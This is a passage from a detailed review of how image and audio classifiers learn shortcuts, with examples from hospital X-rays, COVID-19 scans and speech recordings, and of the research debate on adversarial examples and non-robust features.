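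Zech and colleagues got better evidence about the pneumonia models by changing only the training data. They assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with pneumonia in 5% of each set overall. When both hospitals had the same rate, the model scored 0.739 on new scans from those hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score on new scans from the two hospitals rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Reversing the imbalance gave scores of 0.849 and 0.683. In both cases, the models had learned to use the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals.

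The shortcut's effect on performance at a new hospital is less certain. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so each score there could be off by about 0.09 in either direction. In the original comparison, the model trained on both hospitals did best at Indiana, perhaps because its training scans were more varied. So the shortcut did not make it worse than the other models, although its 0.931 was a misleading guide to its performance elsewhere.

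### COVID-19 and knee X-rays

In the scans from Mount Sinai and NIH, the source of a scan only partly predicted its label. Early in the pandemic, many developers took all their COVID-19 scans from one collection and all their other scans from another, so the source predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) deliberately repeated this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their positive scans came from a collection of 408 images, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, and their negative scans came from NIH. The models did very well on new scans from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on scans from Valencia in Spain.

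Such a loss could have other causes. Images in scientific papers probably show clearer signs of disease than ordinary hospital scans, so the models might have learned real signs that were absent from the Valencian scans. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted a Valencian scan as positive only if a radiologist had seen evidence of COVID-19 in it. The gap remained, as it did when they used simpler models.

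Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the left/right markers, arrows and edges of the image. DeGrave and colleagues tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative scan. The model's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive scan and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None had a larger effect than the markers on the positive scan, and only four did on the negative one. Moving the shoulders of a negative scan to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive scans, raised the odds by a factor of about 700. These results come from single images, but the effects are large for changes that have nothing to do with the lungs.

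DeGrave and colleagues also trained an image generator to make negative scans look positive and positive scans look negative. It changed the markers and borders, but also the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease. The models may therefore have learned something about the disease too. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that this accounts for a minority of the models' performance. One of their reasons is that some irrelevant cues, such as the patient's position, were similar in Valencia, so a test there could not expose the models' use of them.

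Collecting positive and negative scans in the same region did not solve the problem. DeGrave and colleagues trained other models on scans from Valencia alone, but the negative scans came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, in different years. These models also did well on scans from familiar sources and badly on scans from new ones.

According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, Schilling, Hill and Koback trained models to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. No doctor would attempt these tasks. The models did surprisingly well, although *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes the accuracy for refried beans as moderate. The researchers traced the result to cues such as the clinic and the X-ray equipment. There could be a weak real link, since diet affects weight and weight affects knees,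 but the models could also predict the year of the X-ray. Attempts to remove the cues had little success, because a model that could no longer use one cue would start using another that it had not used before.

### Cues that really do indicate sicker patients

Portable scanners are harder to judge than markers and image borders, which are easy to reject because they have no lasting connection with disease. Most of the Mount Sinai scans came from portable machines, which staff bring to patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. A portable scan is therefore a real sign that the patient is very ill, and this will be true at many other hospitals too. A model that uses this sign may predict pneumonia better than one that doesn't.

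But the doctor who ordered the portable scan already knows that the patient is very ill and wants to know what the lungs look like. A model that raises its score because of the scanner repeats the doctor's judgement as if it were a new finding. It also cannot use the scanner to tell one bedridden patient from another.

A model built for a single hospital can still learn a shortcut, such as using the department a scan came from to predict pneumonia. At Mount Sinai, pneumonia appeared in 41.1% of portable scans from inpatient wards and 32.8% of those from the emergency department, and a network could identify the department without error. Zech and colleagues learned why only by looking through the images themselves. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

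Chest drains are an even clearer example of a cue that predicts well for the wrong reason. Doctors insert a drain to treat a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Many of the NIH scans with this diagnosis show a drain, so a model can learn to look for the drain instead of the air. This shortcut would work at any hospital that treats its patients, so tests at new hospitals might never expose it. But the model would tend to miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most urgently. As with asthma in the pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues examined, the correlation is real but results from treatment. Testing the model on untreated patients would show whether it can detect the pneumothorax itself.

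Removing such a cue sometimes improves the predictions. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) deals with the direction of the X-ray beam, which usually enters through the back, but usually through the front for patients who cannot stand. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict the direction from what the classifier computes, and the classifier is trained to prevent this. The resulting model did better at outside hospitals than one with ordinary training, which suggests that the link between beam direction and pneumonia varied from place to place. If a cue works equally well everywhere, removing it may make the predictions worse, and the hospital has to decide whether it wants the best guess about the patient or an independent reading of the image.

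### Shortcuts in general-purpose models

Many developers no longer train a model from scratch. They add a small classifier to a foundation model, which someone else has trained on a large and varied collection of data, usually without labels for any particular task. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* that foundation models introduce shortcuts of their own, even though they don't depend on any single hospital's labels.

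They examined PubMedCLIP, a model that learned to match radiology images with their captions. It doesn't produce a diagnosis to explain, so they adapted LRP to show why it represents two images as similar. For pairs of COVID-19 scans, the reason was often text printed on both. A COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP reached an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. It correctly classified every scan from NIH, all of which were negative. On the more varied collection that supplied the positive scans, its accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the negative scans, though this was only 10 of 25. The overall accuracy did not show this error rate.

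The same happens with ordinary photographs. CLIP, the general model behind PubMedCLIP, relied partly on a printed logo to represent garbage trucks. When Kauffmann and colleagues added the logo to every picture, accuracy at distinguishing types of truck fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, represented photographs of fish largely by the people in them. When every picture contained people and the types of fish appeared in equal numbers, their accuracy at naming the fish fell by 3.6 and 7.5 percentage points, compared with 2.0 points for a network trained with labels in the usual way.

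Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training task more than the data. CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, and printed words and faces are very useful for this. SimCLR and Barlow Twins are trained to recognize that two crops come from the same photograph, and a person in the middle of the picture appears in most crops. Neither task does much to make a model use features of the fish.

A shortcut can make a factory inspection model less accurate when image quality improves. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a simple detector that flags a product as defective if its picture differs too much from pictures of good ones. Heat maps showed that part of the score came from very fine detail in the background. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, which smooths away such detail, the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring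 every picture slightly before passing it to the detector restored nearly all of the lost performance, as did removing the parts of CLIP that respond most to text in the case of the trucks. Both repairs change the shared model, so every later application benefits.

### Diagnosing patients from silence

An easy version of Pfungst's test for sound recordings is to remove the speech and see whether the model can still make the diagnosis. Liu and colleagues did this with a well-known set of recordings for detecting Alzheimer's disease and reached nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts alone. *All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) extended the test to five other datasets. The table shows its results with wav2vec 2.0, a general-purpose speech model, as weighted F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and account for both missed cases and false alarms. "Cleaned silence" means silence after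 software had removed background noise.

| Dataset | Task | Speakers | Full recording | Silence | Cleaned silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired control of speech) | 15 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| UCLASS | Place of recording | 128 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.66 |

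Jouaiti and Ma conclude that silence often works as well as speech, but the evidence varies widely between datasets. It is clearest in UCLASS. Everyone in that dataset stutters, so they had the model predict the recording location instead, which it could do from silence alone. In TORGO, silence beat speech, but the test group contained only about three people. In DAIC-WOZ, 209 of the 275 participants were not depressed, so a model that always predicted "not depressed" would score about 0.66. Models using either speech or silence did not score much higher. In MDVR-KCL, the model failed without speech.

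Silence may also contain signs of disease, because dysarthria affects breathing and a microphone can pick up breaths between words. Jouaiti and Ma acknowledge that they have not identified the cues. The drop after noise removal in four of the five datasets points to background noise, though the software might remove breathing too. In TORGO, a SHAP analysis of another model pointed to loudness, which depends on the microphone and its distance from the speaker. Jouaiti and Ma equalized the volume of the recordings, but the model still scored 0.92 on silence, so other cues remained, as with the knees.

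### Finding shortcuts nobody suspects

Covering the lungs or cutting out the speech works when the auditor knows where the relevant information should be. Jouaiti and Ma cite a study by Haynes and colleagues in which some COVID-19 models did just as well with the lungs covered. But a shortcut can lie inside the relevant region. In *Mask of Truth*, hiding parts of the image gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays, but the scores for glaucoma, an eye disease, showed nothing suspicious. The heat maps could not show whether the glaucoma model used a shortcut, because a model may use the right part of the eye but the wrong feature within it.

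According to *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025), heat maps also do not show that a model responds to an object's size or position, or to the overall colour of an image, and they cannot highlight something that is missing. SpRAy has the same problems when it groups pixel heat maps. Bender, Delzer and colleagues avoid some of these problems by using attributions from deeper layers of the network, but they still found that SpRAy had trouble with complex features and with shortcuts that had very few exceptions in the data.

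An auditor can also examine the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses "shortcut detectives", networks that each test for one property, such as sharpness. If a detective can separate the COVID-19 scans from the others, a diagnostic model could learn to use the same property. Sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, a dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts that the detectives didn't test for. Even a clean dataset can become a problem when someone combines it with another, as DeGrave and colleagues did with data from Valencia.

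### Removing them

Delzer and Bender compared five ways of correcting a model that already relies on a shortcut. They deliberately made the task hard by using little data and very few examples that break the correlation. Several of the methods divide the images into groups by label and shortcut, such as blond women, blond men, non-blond women and non-blond men.

Group DRO continues training but minimizes the error of the worst-performing group instead of the average error. A model that recognizes blond hair by gender does badly on blond men, so training has to change it. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer of the network on a small dataset with groups of equal size.

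Two other methods look for the shortcut inside the network. They compare the activations of images with and without it, which gives a direction v. One of them, P-ClArC, then replaces the activations a of every image with

a − v·vᵀ(a − z)

where v has length 1 and z is the average activation of images without the shortcut. This gives every image the same value along v, so later layers cannot use it. The correction also changes images that never had the shortcut, and it erases useful information if the disease lies partly in the same direction. The related method RR-ClArC leaves the activations alone and penalizes the network during further training for responding to v.

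All four methods require someone to have already found the shortcut and identified which images contain it. The fifth, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, does not require this. It generates counterfactual images, and a teacher, who may be a person, judges whether the relevant feature has really changed. Suppose the method edits a picture of a blond woman until the classifier no longer labels it "blond", and the result is a blond man. The teacher says that the hair is still blond, and the method adds the picture to the training data with that label. After many corrections like this, gender no longer predicts the answer.

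Delzer and Bender report that the methods based on explanations generally did better than the other two, and that Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation was the most consistent. Both helped develop that method, so an independent comparison would be welcome. They also found that every method is affected by how developers choose between versions of a model. Developers test the versions on held-out data, and if those data contain only a handful of blond men, the choice depends largely on luck.

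Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation relies on a teacher's knowledge of the task instead of knowledge of the shortcut. This works for hair colour because anyone can see whether hair is blond. If a teacher wrongly believes that a feature is irrelevant to a disease, the same procedure will train the model to ignore useful information.

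## Non-robust features that predict well but escape human sight

A classifier can also rely on patterns in an image that nobody would notice, however closely they looked. Most of the evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. To make one, an attacker calculates how each pixel affects the score of a wrong label, changes every pixel a tiny amount in the direction that raises that score, and repeats. A photograph of a dog can look unchanged to people while the network labels it "frog". The same alteration often fools other networks, including ones with a different design and different training images.

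Researchers had mostly seen adversarial examples as flaws caused by overfitting or by the odd geometry of inputs with thousands of pixels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that many of these small alterations to the input work by changing features that really predict the label. Training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor ears and tails over equally predictive patterns that people can't see.

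### Useful features and robust features

For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is any function f that turns an input x into a number. They rescale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and they write the label y as +1 or −1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over the data. The average is positive if the feature tends to have the same sign as the label, so it measures how well the two agree. A feature is γ-robustly useful if

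E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

where the minimum is over all permitted perturbations δ, such as every change to the pixels with a total length of at most ε. A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some positive ρ but not γ-robustly useful for any γ of 0 or more. In other words, it predicts the label on ordinary data, but an attacker can cancel or reverse the connection.

Suppose a feature has an average agreement of 0.3 with the label, and a permitted perturbation can shift it by 0.5. Its worst-case agreement is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so it is useful but non-robust. Another feature has an average agreement of 0.6 and can shift by only 0.1, so its worst-case agreement is 0.5 and it is robust. In the simplest version of the training objective, adding the two features together gives an agreement of 0.9, compared with 0.6 for the robust feature alone, so standard training keeps both. Under attack,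 the agreement of the sum could fall to 0.3, while that of the robust feature alone would fall no lower than 0.5. Adversarial training, which trains the network on the worst permitted perturbation of each image, therefore favours dropping the non-robust feature.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) derives how far a perturbation can shift a linear feature. If f(x) = a·x/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a·x over the data, a perturbation of length ε can shift f by at most ε‖a‖/σ. With ε = 0.5 and ‖a‖ = 1, the maximum shift is 0.5 when σ is 1 and 0.1 when σ is 5. A linear feature that varies little across natural images is therefore fragile, because even a small perturbation can shift it by a large amount relative to its normal range.

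Researchers choose the limit ε, using the distance between pixel values as a rough measure of what people would notice. Ilyas and colleagues prove, for a simple case with two bell-shaped clouds of data, that vulnerability to attack comes from a mismatch between this distance and the one implied by the data. They call the mismatch a "misalignment", but it doesn't imply that the network is predicting badly.

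### Training on images that look mislabeled

To test their account, Ilyas and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of feature in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They first trained a network adversarially to make it robust. For each training image, they picked another image at random, adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations in the robust network's last hidden layer as the first image did, and gave it the first image's label. This "robustified" dataset keeps the features that the robust network uses, while anything left of the random image is unrelated to the label. As a control, they built a second dataset the same way, using a network with standard training.

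They then trained new networks on both datasets in the standard way and tested them on the original test images.

| Training data | Training method | Accuracy, no attack | Attack of length 0.25 | Attack of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | Standard | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original images | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robustified images | Standard | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
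| Control images | Standard | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robustified images produced a network with some resistance to attack, so the vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method.

A second experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough by themselves to predict well. Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong label for each training image, added a perturbation too small to see that made a standard network output that label, and then relabeled the image to match. They chose the wrong labels at random in one version of the dataset, and in the other they used the next class in the list, so that each cat became a "deer" and each dog a "frog". To a person, both datasets look like mislabeled photographs.

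New networks trained on these images still did well on the original test images with their correct labels. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.3% with random training labels and 43.7% with shifted ones, where guessing would give 10%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

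The version with shifted labels is more surprising because it pairs the visible features with the wrong labels. A network that learned to call anything that looks like a cat a "deer" would call real cats deer. On the test images, the network gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label only 16.2% of the time, so it had relied more on the invisible pattern than on the visible animal. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a robust network instead, the result reversed, with 65.5% of the answers matching the shifted label and 5.8% correct.

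The invisible patterns were also predictive in a second set of photographs. On CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers had assembled separately, the networks trained with random labels scored 55% and those trained with shifted labels scored 44%.

This could explain why one alteration fools many networks, since networks trained on similar data tend to pick up similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the images with shifted labels. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images.

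### The consequence for explanations

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of a model can be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as the model relies on non-robust features. Heat maps of standard networks often look like static, and several methods make them tidier, for example by averaging the maps of many noisy copies of an image. If the static partly reflects features that the network really uses, tidying the map hides those features and makes the explanation more plausible but less faithful. Getting an explanation that is both faithful and meaningful requires training the model differently, so that it relies on features people recognize.

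In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) compare the heat maps of an adversarially trained network and a standard one on a CT scan of a kidney. The adversarially trained network's map concentrated on the relevant anatomy and changed little when they perturbed the scan, while the standard network's map looked like noise and changed markedly. The clearer map describes a different model, so an auditor can't use it to learn what the standard network is doing. Adversarial training also reduces accuracy, which fell by about 4 percentage points on CIFAR-10.

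### Objections and replies

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several comments on these experiments and the original team's replies in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019).

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the perturbations are not needed, because a network's mistakes reveal what it has learned. Wallace trained a network briefly, to a test accuracy of 63.1%, used it to relabel all 50,000 training images, and discarded every image that it had labeled correctly. That left 18,768 unaltered images, all with wrong labels. A new network trained on these alone reached 49.7% on the ordinary test set. In another experiment, a network learned to read handwritten digits with 91% accuracy from pictures of clothing that a digit classifier had labeled as digits. (Language models can also pass on traits through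 data that look meaningless.)

Engstrom and colleagues agree that information passes from the first network to the second, but reply that it must be about useful features. A half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass "frog". The second network learns from this that green suggests a frog, which is often true. If the first network's mistakes came from features that predict nothing, the second network would do badly on real images. This answers the main objection, although the clothing experiment shows that an image can pass on a feature without being a natural example of it.

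Another possibility is that the perturbations contain faint traces of visible features. An attack that pushes an image towards "cat" may make it slightly more catlike, and when the labels are random, even a slight trace helps to predict them. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with a linear classifier that could use only ten robust features. Trained on the images with random labels, it reached 23.5% on the test set, so visible features explain part of the 63.3% result from those images. Trained on the images with shifted labels, it reached 6.8%, worse than guessing. The 43.7% from the shifted labels is therefore better evidence for invisible features than the 63.3% from the random ones. Engstrom and colleagues agree, and say they designed the shifted version partly for this reason.

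*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples don't exploit any useful feature. Nakkiran trained ten extra networks on CIFAR-10 and searched for perturbations that would fool one target network while the other ten still gave the right answer. These perturbations fooled the target 99.3% of the time but made a newly trained network give the same wrong answer only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for ordinary attacks. Nakkiran then trained a network on images with these perturbations and shifted labels. It gave the correct label for only 2.8% of the test images and the shifted label for 70.8%, because it had learned only the visible features.

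Even ordinary attacks gave mixed results in Nakkiran's version. When the attack limited the total length of the perturbation, as in the original experiment, the network predicted the correct label 33.2% of the time and the shifted label 27.3%. When the attack limited the change to each pixel instead, the network predicted the shifted label 40.4% of the time and the correct label 23.7%. How much a network relies on the invisible pattern rather than the visible one therefore depends on how the researchers make the perturbations.

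Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features in the data. The task was to tell black squares from white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. But a neural network trained until it memorized the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. This fragility comes entirely from overfitting, and stopping the training early prevents it.

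Engstrom and colleagues reply that they meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing the bugs in a model will not make it safe from attack. They also point out that Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer to other networks and that other networks learn nothing from them, as one would expect if ordinary attacks transfer because of useful features.

The definition of a non-robust feature is harder to defend. Goh describes two ways to build a feature that satisfies it. One is to add up many fragile features that are almost useless individually but predict the label well together, which is close to what Ilyas and colleagues meant. The other is to mix a robust, useful feature, such as the colour of the sky, with a fragile feature that predicts nothing. The mixture counts as useful and non-robust, although all of its usefulness comes from something people can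 see. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous, because every dataset has non-robust features in this sense.

Engstrom and colleagues concede that the definition allows such mixtures but say their experiment rules them out as an explanation. An attack on a mixture would change only the useless part. A new network trained with the shifted labels would then associate the colour of the sky with the wrong class and fail on real images, but the networks in the experiment succeeded on them. Goh accepts that the experiment can distinguish the two constructions, but considers it an open problem to find a definition that also does so.

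### Do the features survive a change of training method?

The original experiments all used supervised training, in which the network learns from labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argued that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways. They used the activation-matching method to make robust and non-robust versions of two datasets, then trained networks on them with supervised learning and three methods that need no labels. In contrastive learning, the network learns to match two altered views of the same picture; in masked image modelling, it fills in missing patches; and in diffusion, it removes noise. Li and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy of the same procedure on the original images. A feature's overall score is its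 worst result across the four methods.

On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307, although the two had given almost the same accuracy in the original supervised experiment. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, non-robust features scored 0.645 with supervised learning but only 0.141 with diffusion, while robust features scored 0.880 and 0.861 respectively. Adversarial examples also transferred well between network designs but poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method, and that people are right to think the noise-like patterns miss the essence of an image.

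This conclusion depends on a demanding definition of usefulness. A hospital that runs a supervised classifier needs to know whether the classifier's features predict disease in new patients, not whether a diffusion model could have learned the same features. The test also puts faint patterns at a disadvantage. Training a network to fill in missing patches does little to make it represent patterns too faint to affect how the picture looks, so a low score may mean that the network did not learn a pattern rather than that the pattern fails to predict the label. The results are still evidence against the idea that non-robust features are simply part of the data and that any model could learn them. The philosopher Cameron Buckner has suggested a middle position, that some of these features are artefacts of the interaction between a model and the world.

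Li and colleagues also questioned the robustified dataset, finding that networks trained on it in the standard way were only about 12% accurate against a stronger attack that limits the change to each pixel. Crawford and colleagues found a similar weakness. When each pixel could change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels, an adversarially trained network was right 61.6% of the time, but one trained on robustified images was right only 2.0% of the time. They traced this to non-robust features the second network had learned from the supposedly clean images. Selecting images by what a robust network responds to does not make the next network respond to the same things.

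### Features and bugs in the same attack

An auditor would like to know whether adversarial examples more often exploit useful features or quirks of one network. Crawford and colleagues proposed a way to measure this. For each network under attack, they train four more copies that differ only in their random starting values. They then measure how much the copies' outputs differ between the original image and the adversarial one, and divide this by the usual difference between real images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the copies also classify the altered image differently, so the attack has probably changed a feature that they all use. A score near 0 suggests a quirk of the attacked network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

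The mix depended on the attack's strength. The table gives results for a standard network on CIFAR-10. Strength is the largest change allowed to a pixel, out of 255 brightness levels.

| Attack strength | Network still correct | Successful attacks that score below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The weakest attacks fooled the network on relatively few images and mostly exploited bugs, while stronger attacks nearly always changed shared features. The cut-off of 0.10 is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues think there is probably no sharp boundary between the two kinds. The measure also assumes that all the copies learn the same features, so it would count a genuine feature as a bug if only one network learned it.

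A simpler check gave similar results. Crawford and colleagues took adversarial images of Nakkiran's non-transferable kind and applied the small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes they had used in training. The network then labelled 86% of these images correctly again, compared with fewer than 5% of ordinary adversarial images.

### Small parts of visible things

A feature that people can't see can still be related to what they do see. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small fragments of recognizable patterns, such as part of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Such a fragment can predict the label well but mean nothing to a person who sees it alone.

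To test this, they trained networks on the mislabeled-looking images with shifted labels, so that only non-robust features would help, and evaluated them on robustified images, where only the features of a robust network should predict the label. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks could not beat guessing. They scored between 22% and 24% on nine classes of ImageNet photographs, where guessing gives about 11%, but only 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. These figures probably understate the overlap, because the visible features in the training images pushed the networks towards wrong answers. The results show that some non-robust features are tied to visible ones, but not that most are.

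If Springer and colleagues are right, a faithful explanation of a standard network may still be meaningful to people. Some of what looks like noise in a heat map could be fragments of things that people would recognize in a larger context.

### Accuracy on ordinary and degraded images

Mouton and colleagues repeated the experiment with random labels on five sets of medical images. The non-robust features alone gave a class-averaged accuracy of 81.6% for pneumonia on chest X-rays (guessing gives 50%) and 59.2% for tissue types on microscope slides (guessing gives 11%). They then compared standard networks with adversarially trained ones on ordinary test images and on images degraded by blur, noise, compression and similar changes. The table gives results for two of the datasets.

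| Images | Training | Ordinary images | Degraded images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Standard | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue slides | Adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | Standard | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% |

On every dataset except pneumonia, one of five, the adversarially trained networks did worse on ordinary images but better on degraded ones. Non-robust features can therefore help in a clinic whose images always look like the training data, but do harm where the scanner or software may change. Mouton and colleagues say the choice depends on where people will use the model. Their images were only 32 pixels wide and the degradation was artificial, so we can't tell from these results what would happen at a new hospital.

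Non-robust features may also cause mistakes on unaltered images. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard network with a robust one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The standard network alone classified 10.0% of them correctly, and the robust network alone classified 4.3% correctly. Zhang and colleagues attribute the standard network's mistakes on that 4.3% to misleading fine detail. When they filtered out the finest detail, the standard network classified 31.8% of those photographs correctly.

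That recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because the standard network was wrong on every image in the group by definition, so almost any change to the images could only raise its score. Zhang and colleagues also moved the fine detail from these photographs onto others that both networks had classified correctly, and these received the original wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. They infer that the detail misleads the network only in combination with the rest of its own image. One would also expect this result if many of the photographs were borderline cases. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the images from the group, but a similar number of new ones entered it, so a small crop does not fix the problem.

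### What people can see

People respond to some of these perturbations too. Elsayed and colleagues showed people adversarial images very briefly and asked for a quick answer. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) recounts that the perturbations made people less accurate, but generally not when they had enough time to look. The psychologists Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone asked people to guess which label a machine had given to an adversarial image, and people chose the machine's label more often than chance. But a person may well pick the right label while still seeing the original object, so a correct guess doesn't show that they see what the machine responds to.

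Researchers also disagree about what would count as an adversarial example for a person. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) excludes visual illusions and images that are merely difficult or ambiguous. The usual attacks can't be tried on people directly, because they require calculating how each pixel affects the answer, and human answers also vary from one trial to the next.

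Perturbations are easier to recognize when people see them alone. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) tested whether people could name the class of an image after seeing only its magnified perturbation. They did much better than chance, and better than a network on the same task. At least some perturbations therefore contain shapes that people can identify but are too faint to notice in the perturbed image. An auditor could also magnify a pattern and view it alone, but only after someone has isolated it.

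How the attacked network was trained also makes a large difference to whether perturbations affect people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. Small perturbations designed to fool a standard network had very little effect on their answers, but perturbations of similar size made with adversarially trained networks greatly changed what they saw. The account of Ilyas and colleagues would predict this, because an attack on a robust network can't succeed by changing only the features that people miss.

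*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* reports that images that fool the strongest networks often fool people too. The benchmark counts the network's answer to such an image as an error because it differs from the original label, even though people who see the altered image no longer choose that label either.

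## Real patterns, artefacts, and unfamiliar features that proved sound

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that dividing non-robust features into noise and real patterns leaves out artefacts. These are systematic patterns that an instrument or model produces when it interacts with the world. Unlike noise, artefacts recur under the same conditions, so a model can use them to predict. But they partly reflect the instrument, and anyone who mistakes them for a property of the object will draw false conclusions.

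### Useful once people know the cause

Lens flare is a familiar example. The bright rings in a photograph show roughly where the sun was, but their size and shape depend on the lens. People know what causes the rings, so they aren't misled.

The Doppler shift is easier to misread. A train's horn produces a constant frequency f, but a person standing by the line hears the pitch drop as the train passes and might conclude that the horn has changed its note. If c is the speed of sound and v the speed of the train, the listener hears f·c/(c − v) as the train approaches and f·c/(c + v) after it has passed. For a 400-hertz horn on a train moving at 30 metres per second, that is about 439 hertz and then 368. Dividing the higher pitch by the lower gives (c + v)/(c − v), which does not contain f, so someone who understands the effect can work out the train's speed without knowing the horn's true note.

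Buckner also uses the Gibbs overshoot, which appears when an analyst approximates a signal by adding up sine waves. For a signal that jumps back and forth between −1 and +1, the approximation with n waves is

(4/π)·[sin x + (sin 3x)/3 + … + (sin (2n − 1)x)/(2n − 1)]

Just after each upward jump, this sum rises to about 1.18 before it settles near 1. The peak is still about 1.18 when the number of waves increases from 5 to 125, but it moves from 1/20 of a cycle after the jump to 1/500. An analyst who takes the peak as the signal's height will overestimate it by about 18%. One who knows about the overshoot can use the peak to find the jump, which lies 1/(4n) of a cycle earlier, where n is the number of waves.

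Neural networks produce artefacts too. Early image generators left a faint checkerboard pattern in their pictures. Researchers traced it to the step length of one operation, which interacted badly with the data, and largely removed it by using a different operation. Buckner complained in 2020 that nobody had a comparable theory for non-robust features.

Buckner suggests, among other things, asking what would happen if someone changed the pattern. On a cycling route in Germany, sunlight flickering through one forest gave Buckner migraine auras, jagged shapes that spread across the field of vision. This happened nowhere else in Germany, so the aura perfectly predicted being in that forest. But a medicine that prevented the aura would not have changed the forest, so the aura was not a property of the forest. Buckner concedes that this test may be too strict for some sciences. Forecasters are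 right to use barometers, for example, even though moving the needle doesn't change the weather.

### Why green seems more natural than grue

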